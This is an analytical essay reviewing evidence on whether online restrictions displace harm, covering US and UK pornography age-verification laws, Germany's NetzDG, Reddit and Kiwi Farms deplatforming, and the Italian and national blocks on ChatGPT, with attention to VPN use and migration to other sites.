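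Pornhub restricted access in the 15 states analyzed at different times, from Louisiana in January 2023 to Oklahoma in November 2024. For each state, Brown and colleagues compared devices there with devices in states where Pornhub was still open, from 16 weeks before the restriction to eight weeks after it, and then pooled the 15 comparisons. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the open states from the change in the restricted one. If weekly Pornhub use fell from ten minutes to five in a restricted state and from ten to nine elsewhere, for example, the method would attribute four minutes of the five-minute fall to the restriction.

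This comparison is valid only if use in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the restriction. Their trends were nearly the same beforehand, when the gap between them shifted by about 0.05 minutes a week. After Pornhub restricted access, use in the affected states fell by 0.76 minutes a week from a base of 1.40, or 54%. These averages are small because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.

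For the 25 leading adult sites together, the average device's 4.68 minutes a week divided up like this:

| What happened to the time | Minutes a week | Out of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that never complied | 2.29 | About 50 |
| Continued on complying sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | About 30 |
| Moved from complying to noncompliant sites | 0.49 | About 10 |
| Stopped | 0.49 | About 10 |

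People were already spending the 50 hours in the top row on XVideos, XNXX and similar sites before the laws, and they continued without interruption. Only ten hours migrated.

The 30 hours are less certain, because the records do not show whether a device was using a VPN. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on sites that should have been closed to them. Some of that time could come from users who verified their age legally, or from devices that Comscore's areas placed on the wrong side of a state border. When Brown and colleagues kept only the areas with more than 80% of their population in one state, the fall in Pornhub use was about 60% instead of 54%. Border errors therefore probably explain only a little of the apparent VPN use.

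### Putting the numbers into the formula

These results supply three of the four terms in the formula for the net cut in harm, s × e × (1 − m × h). Complying sites had about half of the time, so coverage, s, is 0.5. Of those 50 hours, 20 left the complying sites, so the effect there, e, is 0.4. Ten of the 20 went to noncompliant sites, so the migration share, m, is 0.5. If an hour does the same harm on every site, relative harm, h, is 1:

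**0.5 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.10, a net cut of 10%**

The study does not address h, and the result depends heavily on it. If the noncompliant sites are twice as harmful per hour, the 10 hours that moved to them do as much harm as the 20 that left the compliant sites would have, so the laws do not reduce harm. If they are three times as harmful, the laws increase harm by 10%.

Whether h is near 2 depends on the harm in question. The laws are meant to stop children seeing pornography, and for that purpose an hour on XVideos is presumably about as bad as an hour on Pornhub. Harm to the people in the videos could differ more between sites. Pornhub removed all its unverified videos after a newspaper column about child abuse material on the site, and a study by Madio and colleagues, cited by Brown and colleagues, found that users moved to its competitors that time too. If the competitors host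 more footage of people who never agreed to it, h is above 1 for that harm, though nobody has measured by how much.

The formula assumes that the 30 hours that continued through VPNs were as harmful as before, but VPNs can also add risks. Ford (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws*, a think-tank paper critical of the laws, warns that many free VPNs carry malware or leak users' data. If using VPNs made those 30 hours a third more harmful, the added harm would cancel the gain from the ten hours that stopped.

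The formula also gives a rough idea of how much noncompliance reduced the net cut. XVideos and XNXX together had 1.75 of the 4.68 minutes, so coverage would have been 0.88 instead of 0.5 if they had complied. With the same e, the net cut would have been about 18% if half the displaced time still moved to other sites, and about 36% if none did. The true figure would probably lie between the two, since most of the displaced users went to these two sites.

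### Did users scatter to the fringe?

The panel data provide little support for the claim by Aylo, Pornhub's owner, that its users moved to darker parts of the internet. About 97% of the time that users shifted to other sites went to XVideos and XNXX. Sites outside the top 25 accounted for about a quarter of all time spent on adult sites before the laws, and they saw no noticeable gain afterward.

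Brown and colleagues found that time on TikTok and Reddit, which both carry some adult material, may have risen, but the estimates are imprecise. Even with X included, the total increase is less than half the drop in time spent on adult sites. Use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, did not rise, which makes it less likely that people had switched to browsing that the software misses.

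The software does not record private browsing, where much pornography use may take place. Also, 87% of the devices were computers, while Pornhub says that about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. Private browsing does not get anyone past a state block, so missing it should not distort the comparison between states much, but the people in the data may not be typical. The follow-up lasted only eight weeks, and a slow drift to obscure sites could take longer.

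A more basic reason for caution is that American users did not need lesser-known sites, because two of the three best-known ones were still open and free. In a country where every leading site checked ages, someone trying to avoid the checks would have to use a less prominent site.

### What searches and visits can and cannot show

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) also studies these laws, but with data from Google Trends, which scores a search term's popularity from 0 to 100, where 100 is its busiest week. The paper compares each state with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its searches before the law. In a trial run for Louisiana, the mix for "pornhub" was 31% Alabama, with most of the rest from Oklahoma, Maryland, Illinois and Delaware.

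Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than in the synthetic version. Searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher, those for VPNs 23.6% higher, and those for "porn" 4.3% higher. Lang and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance and reran the analysis in 3,200 variations, changing the start date and the statistical method, among other things. Nearly all the variations showed a fall for Pornhub and a rise for XVideos, while about 81% showed a rise for VPNs. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same three main figures.

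After the laws, searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches, so for every 300 Pornhub searches and 100 XVideos searches before the laws, there were about 147 and 148 afterward. The total fell from 400 to 295, or by roughly a quarter. XVideos gained 48 searches while Pornhub lost 153, which suggests that about a third of the lost searches moved to XVideos. Brown and colleagues found that half of the lost time moved.

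Much of that difference probably comes from VPNs. Google locates a search by the internet address it comes from, so when a Texan switches on a VPN and searches for Pornhub, the search counts for another state and the Texan appears to have given up. Counting VPN users among those who left makes the share who moved to XVideos look smaller than it was. Aylo's reported 80% drop in Louisiana traffic may also count VPN users as lost visitors, if the company locates them by internet address too. Search data also exclude anyone who types in an address or uses a bookmark, though over five years searches correlated fairly closely with the two sites' actual traffic (0.81 and 0.84).

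*Are You 18?* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared visits to 24 popular adult sites in five states with the laws and ten without. According to Brown and colleagues, it also found that visits shifted from complying to noncompliant sites and fell overall. Visits are closer to behaviour than searches are, but a five-second visit counts the same as a half-hour one.

| Study | What it counts | Where a VPN user appears | Adult sites covered |
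|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Minutes on each device | Home state | More than 200,000 |
| Lang and colleagues | Google searches | Wherever the VPN server is | 2 by name |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Visits to each site | Probably wherever the VPN server is | 24 |

All three show changes in the same direction, which is reassuring because their data have such different faults. The panel is the best guide to the size of each response because only it distinguishes people who stopped from people who hid their location.

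Ford's Google search data cover a longer period, through September 2025. Searches for "VPN" jumped by about 47% in the week Pornhub blocked a state, then subsided over roughly 20 weeks. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and were still about 25% higher at the end. People may have kept using VPNs after the searches subsided, because someone who has installed one has no reason to look for it again. The lasting rise in searches for "free porn" is a better sign that some people changed their habits for good, but it doesn't show which sites they ended up on.

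### Britain, where the leading sites complied

User-to-user pornography services have had to check ages throughout Britain since 25 July 2025. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers the first months of this duty. The ten most popular pornography sites now all check ages. XVideos and XNXX do so in Britain, so technical limits do little to explain why they ignored the American state laws.

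Compliance is less common below the top ten sites. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular sites had checks and another ten blocked British visitors, while the other 26 were open to anyone. When Ofcom grouped about 200 leading sites by their traffic before the duty began, around 90% of the busier ones had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the quieter ones. The law applies equally to all of them, but a small site has less money for checks and, if it depends on advertising, more to fear from losing visitors.

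When only prominent sites follow a rule, it can also change which sites are prominent over time. The number of top 100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, because sites without checks have become more popular and moved up the ranking. Something similar happened in the American search data, where XVideos drew level with Pornhub.

To see where visitors went, Ofcom compared 41 sites that had used checks since the duty began with 17 that had gone without them throughout. Average daily visitors fell sharply at the sites with checks. Ten of the 17 sites without checks grew, by 8% to 365%, and one went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000. The largest percentage rises were at sites that had started with very little traffic, but average daily visitors across all 17 stayed broadly stable.

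That average is hard to reconcile with the more dramatic accounts. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025) took an early *Washington Post* analysis of 90 sites as proof that the checks drive users to unregulated sites and achieve nothing for children. Ofcom's figures do show some sites gaining many visitors, but the 17 other sites did not gain nearly as many as the 41 sites lost. The rest may have gone to some of the thousands of sites outside the sample, used a VPN, visited fewer sites, or stopped visiting them. Ofcom lists most of these explanations but cannot say how much each contributed.

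It is hard to tell where users in Britain went. American laws took effect state by state, so researchers could compare states with and without them, but Britain's duty began everywhere on one day, leaving no such comparison within the country. Ofcom's visitor numbers are also estimates from Similarweb, a web analytics company, and they count the same person separately on each site and device.

That double counting may explain why the British market looks so much more scattered than the American one. The ten leading sites had only about a fifth of all British visitors to adult sites, whereas Pornhub, XVideos and XNXX alone accounted for half the time spent in the American panel. Someone who spends an hour on one site and opens nine others for a few seconds counts as ten visitors, one for each site. Similarweb's list also includes adult sites that are not pornographic, such as lingerie shops.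 The leading sites would therefore seem much more important to a regulator who measured coverage by time than to one who measured it by visitors.

Ofcom concludes that age checks work at individual sites when operators set them up properly, but not yet across the sector. In the formula's terms, e is high wherever there is a proper check, but coverage has gaps and some of the displaced activity moves into them. The conclusion is reasonable, but Ofcom has firmer evidence for the first half than for the second. Traffic at sites with checks fell sharply soon after the duty took effect. The evidence that migration is holding the sector back comes from 17 open sites and a fairly small study of children.

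### What the children did

The main gap in the American evidence is that Comscore's panel contains only adults, whom the laws were never meant to stop. Ford estimates that there are about 25 adult users of pornography for every user aged 13 to 17. If the laws deterred the same proportion of both groups, nearly all the reduction in viewing time came from adults, who were legally allowed to watch.

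Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence of how teenagers responded. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs, and teenagers may do the same. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without. Children probably account for some of the use on shared family computers, so this suggests that the laws worked better on children than on adults. Total use fell by no more than 15% in any group.

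Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) used software to record the sites that 701 children aged 8 to 14 opened on their devices over a 28-day period between October 2025 and March 2026. Fifty-four of the children (8%) opened a pornography site, and together they opened 257 different ones. Of these sites, 46% had age checks, 47% were open and 7% blocked British visitors. Most of the 54 children used a search engine to reach a pornography site at least once.

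The software counted any visit longer than a second, even to a page that only asked for proof of age, so a recorded visit does not show that a child saw pornography. Nearly two-thirds of the visits lasted under ten seconds, which suggests that children were trying one site after another. About half of the 54 children opened only sites with age checks. The rest, 4% of all the children, opened at least one site without checks and so most likely did see pornography there.

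The open sites received 1,137 of the 4,062 visits, or 28%, so they matter less by this measure than the 47% suggests. But on many visits to sites with checks, children were not simply turned away. XVideos shows visitors a page of images before it asks their age, and children spent nearly seven hours there in total, compared with 51 minutes on Pornhub, where the check came first. Ofcom notes that the children may have seen nothing explicit in that time, but it recommends putting the check in front of everything, because any other arrangement relies on the site to keep explicit content off its preview pages.

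The study can show change over time for only five children, who visited pornography sites both in this round and in an earlier one, before Pornhub had checks. Their visits to Pornhub dropped from 122 to eight, but four of the five opened more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the earlier round, for 26 minutes. In the later round he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on a single site with no check. The checks worked at Pornhub but failed overall for him, though one boy's case can't show how common this is, and he was a few months older in the later round. Ofcom does not compare the two rounds more widely because it changed how it recruited and screened the families.

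The study may also have missed the children who were best at avoiding checks, because switching on a personal VPN on an iPhone turned off the software that recorded the child's browsing. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Others may have done so but not wanted to admit it.

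One child in the panel of 701 spent more time on pornography than all the others combined. Every visit was to one of seven sites for hentai, explicit Japanese-style animation, and none of the seven had an age check. Ofcom left this child out of its averages, which is sensible if the aim is to describe a typical visitor. Including the child raises the share of children's time on pornography sites that was spent on sites without age checks from about a quarter to more than 60%. Whether most of the remaining exposure is on sites with checks or on obscure ones without them therefore depends on how many such children there are, and a sample with 54 visitors is far too small to estimate that.

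## When communities are pushed off large platforms, does harm grow elsewhere?

Someone who finds Pornhub closed can switch to another site in seconds, but an online community can move only if its members go to the same place at about the same time. Losing a large platform therefore disrupts a community more. The members who move may be the angriest, and they may be harder to monitor on the new site. Researchers have looked for both effects in Germany, after a law made large platforms remove more content, and elsewhere, after companies chose to expel communities.

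### Germany's two-million-user law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, became law in October 2017, with penalties from January 2018. It required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to delete clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint or risk fines of up to €50 million. Smaller networks had no such duty. Telegram was also exempt until spring 2021 because the authorities treated it as a messaging service.

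Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared Twitter followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) with followers of its Austrian counterpart, the Freedom Party. The two groups share a language and much of their politics, but the law covered only people in Germany. The sample was 1,337 accounts and about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion, from 18 months before the penalties began to 18 months after. Perspective, a Google tool, scored each tweet from 0 to 1 for toxicity, roughly how likely it is to drive people out of a discussion.

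German tweets became about 0.02 less toxic relative to the others, against an average score of 0.43. Hateful original tweets fell by around 10%. At that rate, a user who had been posting nine attacks on people's identity a month would post about one fewer. Most of the change came from moderately hostile tweets, and the most hateful ones stayed about as common as before.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found a similar fall of 5% in the toxicity of AfD followers' tweets about refugees. They found a larger fall of 19% among users whose tweets had been the most toxic before the law, but this figure deserves less weight because people picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average later, even without a new law.

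To test whether the law drove hateful users off Twitter, Andres and Slivko measured the share of accounts that tweeted on these subjects before the law but never after it. The share was 20% in Germany and 24% in the comparison group, so the law did not seem to drive people away. But they drew their sample from the parties' follower lists in May 2020, which left out anyone who had closed or lost their account by then. The test was therefore least able to find the people most likely to have moved elsewhere.

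Jiménez Durán and his co-authors also found that the number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany rose by about 8%, relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia and to other countries. This is decent evidence that stricter moderation didn't reduce the large platforms' total number of users, but a few thousand extremists could have moved to Telegram without noticeably changing that total.

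The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) has studied the German far right on platforms the law doesn't cover. The far right's presence there shows that hateful users had other places to post, but not how many moved because of the law, since a group can open a Telegram channel and keep its Facebook page.

### Fewer attacks on refugees

The number of attacks on refugees is a better test of whether the gains lasted after users moved to other platforms, because it includes attacks regardless of where they were planned. If the law had only moved the planning to Telegram, that number should not have changed.

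Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a register of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents between 2016 and 2019, most of them damage to refugees' homes. They compared municipalities with many AfD followers on Facebook, where the law should have mattered most, with those that had few. Before the law, incidents followed similar trends in both. Afterwards, each standard deviation of followers per head (a typical gap between municipalities) was associated with about 1% fewer incidents, and the difference lasted until the data ended.

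A general decline in anger about refugees would not explain the effect, because incidents rose relative to elsewhere in places with more AfD voters, as opposed to AfD Facebook followers. The effect was also twice as large for incidents with several perpetrators as for those with one, as we would expect if the law made attacks harder to organise. This result is less certain, because the researchers could establish the number of perpetrators in only 9% of cases. A survey found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees, so the law probably hindered attackers without changing their minds.

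They also built a synthetic Germany out of 21 other countries, the method Lang and colleagues used for American states, and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. I would rely more on the comparison within Germany, because countries record hate crimes very differently.

The gain was small, and it held for two years while the law did not cover Telegram. Nobody has extended the municipal comparison past 2019, so it doesn't show whether extremists later learned to organise just as effectively on Telegram.

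### Two communities that Reddit expelled

Companies also remove whole communities on their own initiative. In November 2017 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of user-run forums, banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates and often blame women for it. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. In both cases the forum's organisers set up a replacement website and urged members to follow.

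Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, collected the posts from 120 days before each measure on Reddit and 120 days after it on the new site. They fitted a line to the daily figures on each side and measured the jump between the two lines. Daily posts dropped at once by 55% for the Trump forum and 73% for the incel forum. These are the figures that people usually quote, but their counts for the whole period look different:

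| | Trump forum | Incel forum |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on Reddit, 120 days before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts on the new site, 120 days after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| People posting on Reddit | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting on the new site | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Immediate change in daily posts | −55% | −73% |
| Immediate change in the share of toxic posts | +42% | Not significant |

Over four months, the new Trump site had only 10% fewer posts than the old forum, and the new incel site had 15% more. Both started low and grew. The researchers suspect that the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 explain the Trump site's growth. The incel forum had been growing quickly before Reddit banned it, so without the ban it would probably have been much larger four months later. By the fitted lines, the new incel site was then publishing about 4,700 posts a day,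 roughly the forum's rate on the day of the ban, so the ban set the community's output back by about four months.

The loss of people was larger and lasted longer. The number of posters fell by 52% in one community and 87% in the other, and far fewer newcomers arrived. Those who remained posted more on average, mainly because the keenest members were the ones who moved. Users whom the researchers could match by username across the two sites posted less after the move, typically a little over half as much as before on the Trump site. The most active quarter of them cut their posting to about a quarter of its earlier level.

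Toxicity increased on the Trump site but barely changed on the incel site. Among posts on the Trump site that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or "leftists", the share that Perspective scored as highly toxic rose by 42%. It rose by about a third among users the researchers tracked by name, so the departure of milder members can't fully explain the increase. The researchers attributed the drop in activity to losing Reddit's reach and the rise in toxicity to losing its moderators.

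Whether harm grew depends on how the posts cause it. If the 42% jump had lasted the full four months (it shrank with time), the Trump site would have carried about 28% more toxic posts than the old forum (0.90 × 1.42). But only about half as many people were posting there, and if the number of readers fell in proportion, people saw about 38% fewer toxic posts in total. The ban would then have reduced harm that comes from exposure, such as drawing in new members. It may still have increased the harm that a few dozen committed people can do together, which hardly depends on the number of readers.

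### The attempt to take down Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members track and harass individuals, some of whom have killed themselves. Reddit could close a forum on its own servers, but Kiwi Farms had its own website and backups, so its opponents had to persuade one service provider after another to drop it. A Canadian trans activist started a campaign to do so in August 2022, after someone on the forum falsely reported a murder to send armed police to her home.

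On 3 September Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, stopped protecting the forum. A Russian competitor took over but dropped it two days later. Internet carriers then blocked the forum, and it was down for about a week in September and another in October.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) had been collecting the forum's public posts for years, 10.1 million in all. *No Easy Way Out* reports that activity fell by about half. While the forum was down, its users went to its Telegram channels, and on some days in October and November the forum and channels together had more messages than the forum alone had before. The users returned once the forum was back. There was no significant move to Lolcow Farm, the forum's main rival.

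The campaign mostly drove off casual users, 87% of whom left. About half of the core users, the 9% who had written 80% of the posts, stayed. These shares alone imply that about 42% of the earlier posting would continue, close to the halving that the researchers saw. Publicity also brought in people who had never heard of the forum. Google searches for it rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's decision. The 1,488 newcomers were at first at least twice as toxic as they were a few weeks later, when they matched the older members.

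The campaigners lost interest within weeks, but the forum's operator founded his own hosting company and built his own protection against attacks. The forum at one point returned to its earlier level of activity, before moving mainly to the dark web in mid-2023. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off services is unlikely to work well unless the authorities can also stop the people who keep the site running, for example by arresting them.

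The study had no data on how many people the forum's members harassed offline, which matters most here. A handful of people on a forum like this can ruin someone's life, and half of the forum's core members were still there.

### What a ban does to an individual's audience

Unlike a community, which can rebuild together, a banned celebrity has to persuade an audience to follow. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver et al., 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 people by YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter between 2016 and 2021. Those banned included politicians, broadcasters and internet personalities, many of them from the far right.

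The researchers tracked Google searches for each person and visits to their Wikipedia page, because these capture interest wherever the person goes next. They compared people who had just been banned with people who were banned later. A year after a ban, searches were 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and Wikipedia visits were 43% lower. These estimates have wide margins (46% to 75% for searches), but even a 46% fall is large. The estimates may also be too low, since many bans follow a scandal that itself brings attention.

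This is the best evidence that removal reduces reach across the whole internet, because it covers over a hundred cases and doesn't depend on identifying the right new platform. Search data captures casual interest well, but it is a poor measure of loyal audiences, who are the most likely to move. Someone who has joined a banned broadcaster's Telegram channel may watch every video without ever typing the name into Google.

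Temporary bans also reduced attention, which makes them attractive if permanent bans push people to settle elsewhere. There is some evidence that permanent bans do this. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) studied Gettr, a copy of Twitter popular with the American far right. It compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had suspended with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the suspended users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of the others, who mostly stayed on Twitter.

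The difference was clearest in January 2022, when the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, brought a wave of new users, and quit ten days later. Many newcomers and older members then stopped using the site. Users suspended from Twitter did not leave any faster than before, since they could not go back.

People with accounts on both Gettr and Twitter were less toxic on Gettr, with a median score of 0.04 against 0.09. Mekacher and colleagues think this is because Twitter gave them opponents to abuse, and their tweets were more hostile when they mentioned people they disagreed with. So moving to a fringe site does not always raise toxicity, although it did for the Trump forum. Users have less to fight about on a site where everyone agrees, but they may do more planning there. The researchers also saw the structure of Gettr's Portuguese-language network change in the run-up to the January 2023 riots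 in Brasília, which is a reason for concern but not evidence that Gettr caused them.

Shutting down a fringe platform seems to achieve less than banning someone from a mainstream one. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, another network popular with the American right. Research cited in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study of influencers found that Parler's users did not reduce their overall use of fringe platforms. They had already left mainstream platforms or had never relied on them, and they could move to several similar sites. A broadcaster banned from YouTube has no equivalent platform to move to.

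### Hostility that comes back

The formula for the net cut in harm treats covered and uncovered systems as separate, but many people use both. In *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2023) followed members of three banned Reddit forums for 18 weeks after the bans. These were the Trump forum, the incel forum and r/GenderCritical, which was hostile to trans women. They identified 1,478 people who posted on a replacement site and still posted elsewhere on Reddit. They paired each with a member of the same forum who had posted in a similar way before the ban but appeared to use only Reddit afterwards.

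After the bans, users who stayed only on Reddit became more toxic there, and so did those who also used the replacement site. The increase was larger for those who used both, by a further 23% for the Trump forum, 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for the incel forum. Among Trump supporters, the gap widened by about 2% a week. They also spent more of their time on Reddit in forums similar to the banned one.

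The timing is consistent with the new site causing this. Most users first posted there between weeks eight and twelve, and the gap started to grow faster after about week eight. But people may join an angrier site because they are getting angrier, and matching them on their behaviour before the ban can't rule this out. The results for the incel forum are also weaker, and the steady widening of its toxicity gap could be chance. Its members had another forum on Reddit, r/Braincels, where they could carry on much as before.

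In the formula, this spillover lowers e, the effect on the covered platform, because some of the harm it removed comes back. Few people were involved, which limits the damage. For the Trump forum, Russo and colleagues found 1,016 people active on both sites and 10,829 who seemed to use only Reddit, so about one in twelve used both. The true share would be higher if some of those who seemed to use only Reddit were on the new site under another name, which is possible.

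### Smaller and sometimes more extreme

These cases have a common cause. A community that leaves a large platform no longer reaches strangers through the platform's search results and recommendations, and the platform no longer restrains what its members say. Casual members and newcomers, who were there only for convenience, drop out. Committed members move with the community, and some of them behave worse without the platform's moderators.

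| Case | What fell | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| NetzDG | Hateful tweets by about 10%, and attacks on refugees slightly | The most hateful tweets |
| Trump forum | People posting, by 52% | Toxicity, which rose |
| Incel forum | People posting, by 87% | Posts over four months |
| Kiwi Farms | Activity, by about half | Half of the core members |
| Banned influencers | Searches, by 63% | Loyal audiences, which nobody measured |
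| Parler | Use of Parler | Use of fringe platforms overall |

For a displaced community, relative harm, h, is probably below 1 for recruitment but could be well above 1 for harassment or violence by a small group. A regulator mainly worried about children stumbling on extremist material has good reason to want it off the large platforms, but one worried about future attacks should also want to know where the community's core members have gone.

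Criminologists have argued for decades about whether preventing crime in one place just moves it to another. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and street lighting. Some crime moved in 26% of 574 comparisons. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not target. When crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the targeted area.

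This is a sensible first guess for online rules too, and the evidence so far roughly matches it. When Americans spent less time on complying pornography sites, half of that time moved elsewhere. Something like the reverse happened in Austria, where hateful Twitter users also became somewhat less toxic after the German law, although it did not apply to them.

Street crime is an imperfect guide to displacement online. A burglar who moves to another street has to learn it and may be caught there, while a forum's members can all move by following one link, often to a site with no one in charge. Evaluations of crime prevention also tend to look for displacement in nearby streets, and the internet has no equivalent area to check. I expect displacement online to be partial, as it is with street crime, but more often substantial, especially where an organiser has already prepared the new site.

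### Why counting links can mislead

Researchers often start by counting the links a displaced group shares to find where it has gone. When ISD did this in 2025 for Islamic State and al-Qaeda, it found 15,209 links to one self-hosted server (run by its operator without relying on a commercial platform), compared with 5,807 to Telegram.

The server received more than twice as many links as Telegram, but link counts do not measure audience size. A propagandist who expects deletions may post the same video with a dozen backup links, and each one counts even if nobody clicks on it. People who already follow a Telegram channel see its posts without needing a link, so the count probably understates Telegram's importance to readers.

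The links do show that a network depends on the servers that host its files. If its posts keep linking to files on one server, taking that server down would break thousands of links at once, including old ones in channels that moderators never found. How long they stayed broken would depend on whether the operator had a backup and somewhere to host it, as the operator of Kiwi Farms did.

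## What happens when popular tools are blocked by name?

Reddit could expel two forums because it ran the site they were on. A government or employer that objects to someone else's product usually has to block it by name instead. A blocklist leaves every other product available, whereas an approved list limits people to the products on it and requires them to ask before using anything else.

Suppose an office's staff could choose among 500 AI tools and the employer blocks the ten best known. The blocklist covers most use at first, because those ten tools account for most of it, but its coverage falls as people move to other tools. Staff can also use any new chatbot as soon as it launches. If the employer instead allowed only approved tools, coverage would not fall in this way, but somebody would have to review every request, and staff would go without useful tools while they waited. Neither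 policy covers chatbots that staff open on their own phones.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train it. The service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Because the ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, economists could compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries, using public records of activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code.

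*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published while Italy's ChatGPT ban was still in force, compared about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software, but they recovered afterwards.

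The paper calls this a 50% fall in output, but only about 2.4% of these developers made a release on a normal day, and fewer than 1,000 of the developers were in Italy. The fall therefore amounts to roughly a dozen fewer developers making a release each day. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, showed no clear fall, and neither did the work of developers who listed no organisation.

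Italians also looked for ways around the ban. Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Use of one part of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, was about 9% higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had lost two days' work finding a workaround.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a revision of the earlier study, no longer found an overall fall in output after Italy banned ChatGPT. It used data on more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days. One possible reason is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been wasting their time, since another study had found 52% of its answers to programming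 questions wrong. The clearest loss was in routine work, where Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a bug report or request on a project).

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the ban and the four after it. Italian output was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. Output fell most among the newest quarter of users, by about 15%, which is the reverse of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. The longer study period can't fully explain the conflict, because *Beyond Code* also found a fall of about 8% in the first week. The ban probably had a small and temporary effect, and it is unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

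Neither team found that users moved to lesser-known tools, and few such tools were available in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give later European release dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, in which case neither would have been available that April.

Bonabi and colleagues could test only one substitute, GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant. If developers had switched to it, output should have fallen less on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2% on those projects and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. The researchers treat the two figures as similar and see no evidence of switching. The gap is consistent with switching, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether it happened.

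### Countries where ChatGPT was never available

OpenAI bars users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and China also restricts foreign chatbots. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists in such countries used ChatGPT anyway. They took thousands of abstracts written before its release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to tell the two versions apart. They then ran the software on preprints, papers that researchers post before a journal accepts them.

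By August 2023, the software flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. The gap opened before the first major Chinese chatbot became publicly available, so domestic products are unlikely to explain it. With controls for subject and date, use in restricted countries was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher on a server used mainly for physics, mathematics and computing.

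Scientists who don't write in English at work have more use for a tool that polishes English, which could explain the higher use in countries without access to ChatGPT. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found more use where ChatGPT was unavailable. Scimex's *Which scientists are using AI-generated language in their research papers?* describes a later analysis of more than a million papers that found heavier use in countries with fewer English speakers. Demand therefore probably accounts for much of the gap. The restrictions did not prevent widespread use, but they may have reduced it.

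In the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT had no major rival, estimated use did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries. This is weak evidence, because the software wrongly flagged 2% to 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, and estimated use in those weeks was barely higher than that.

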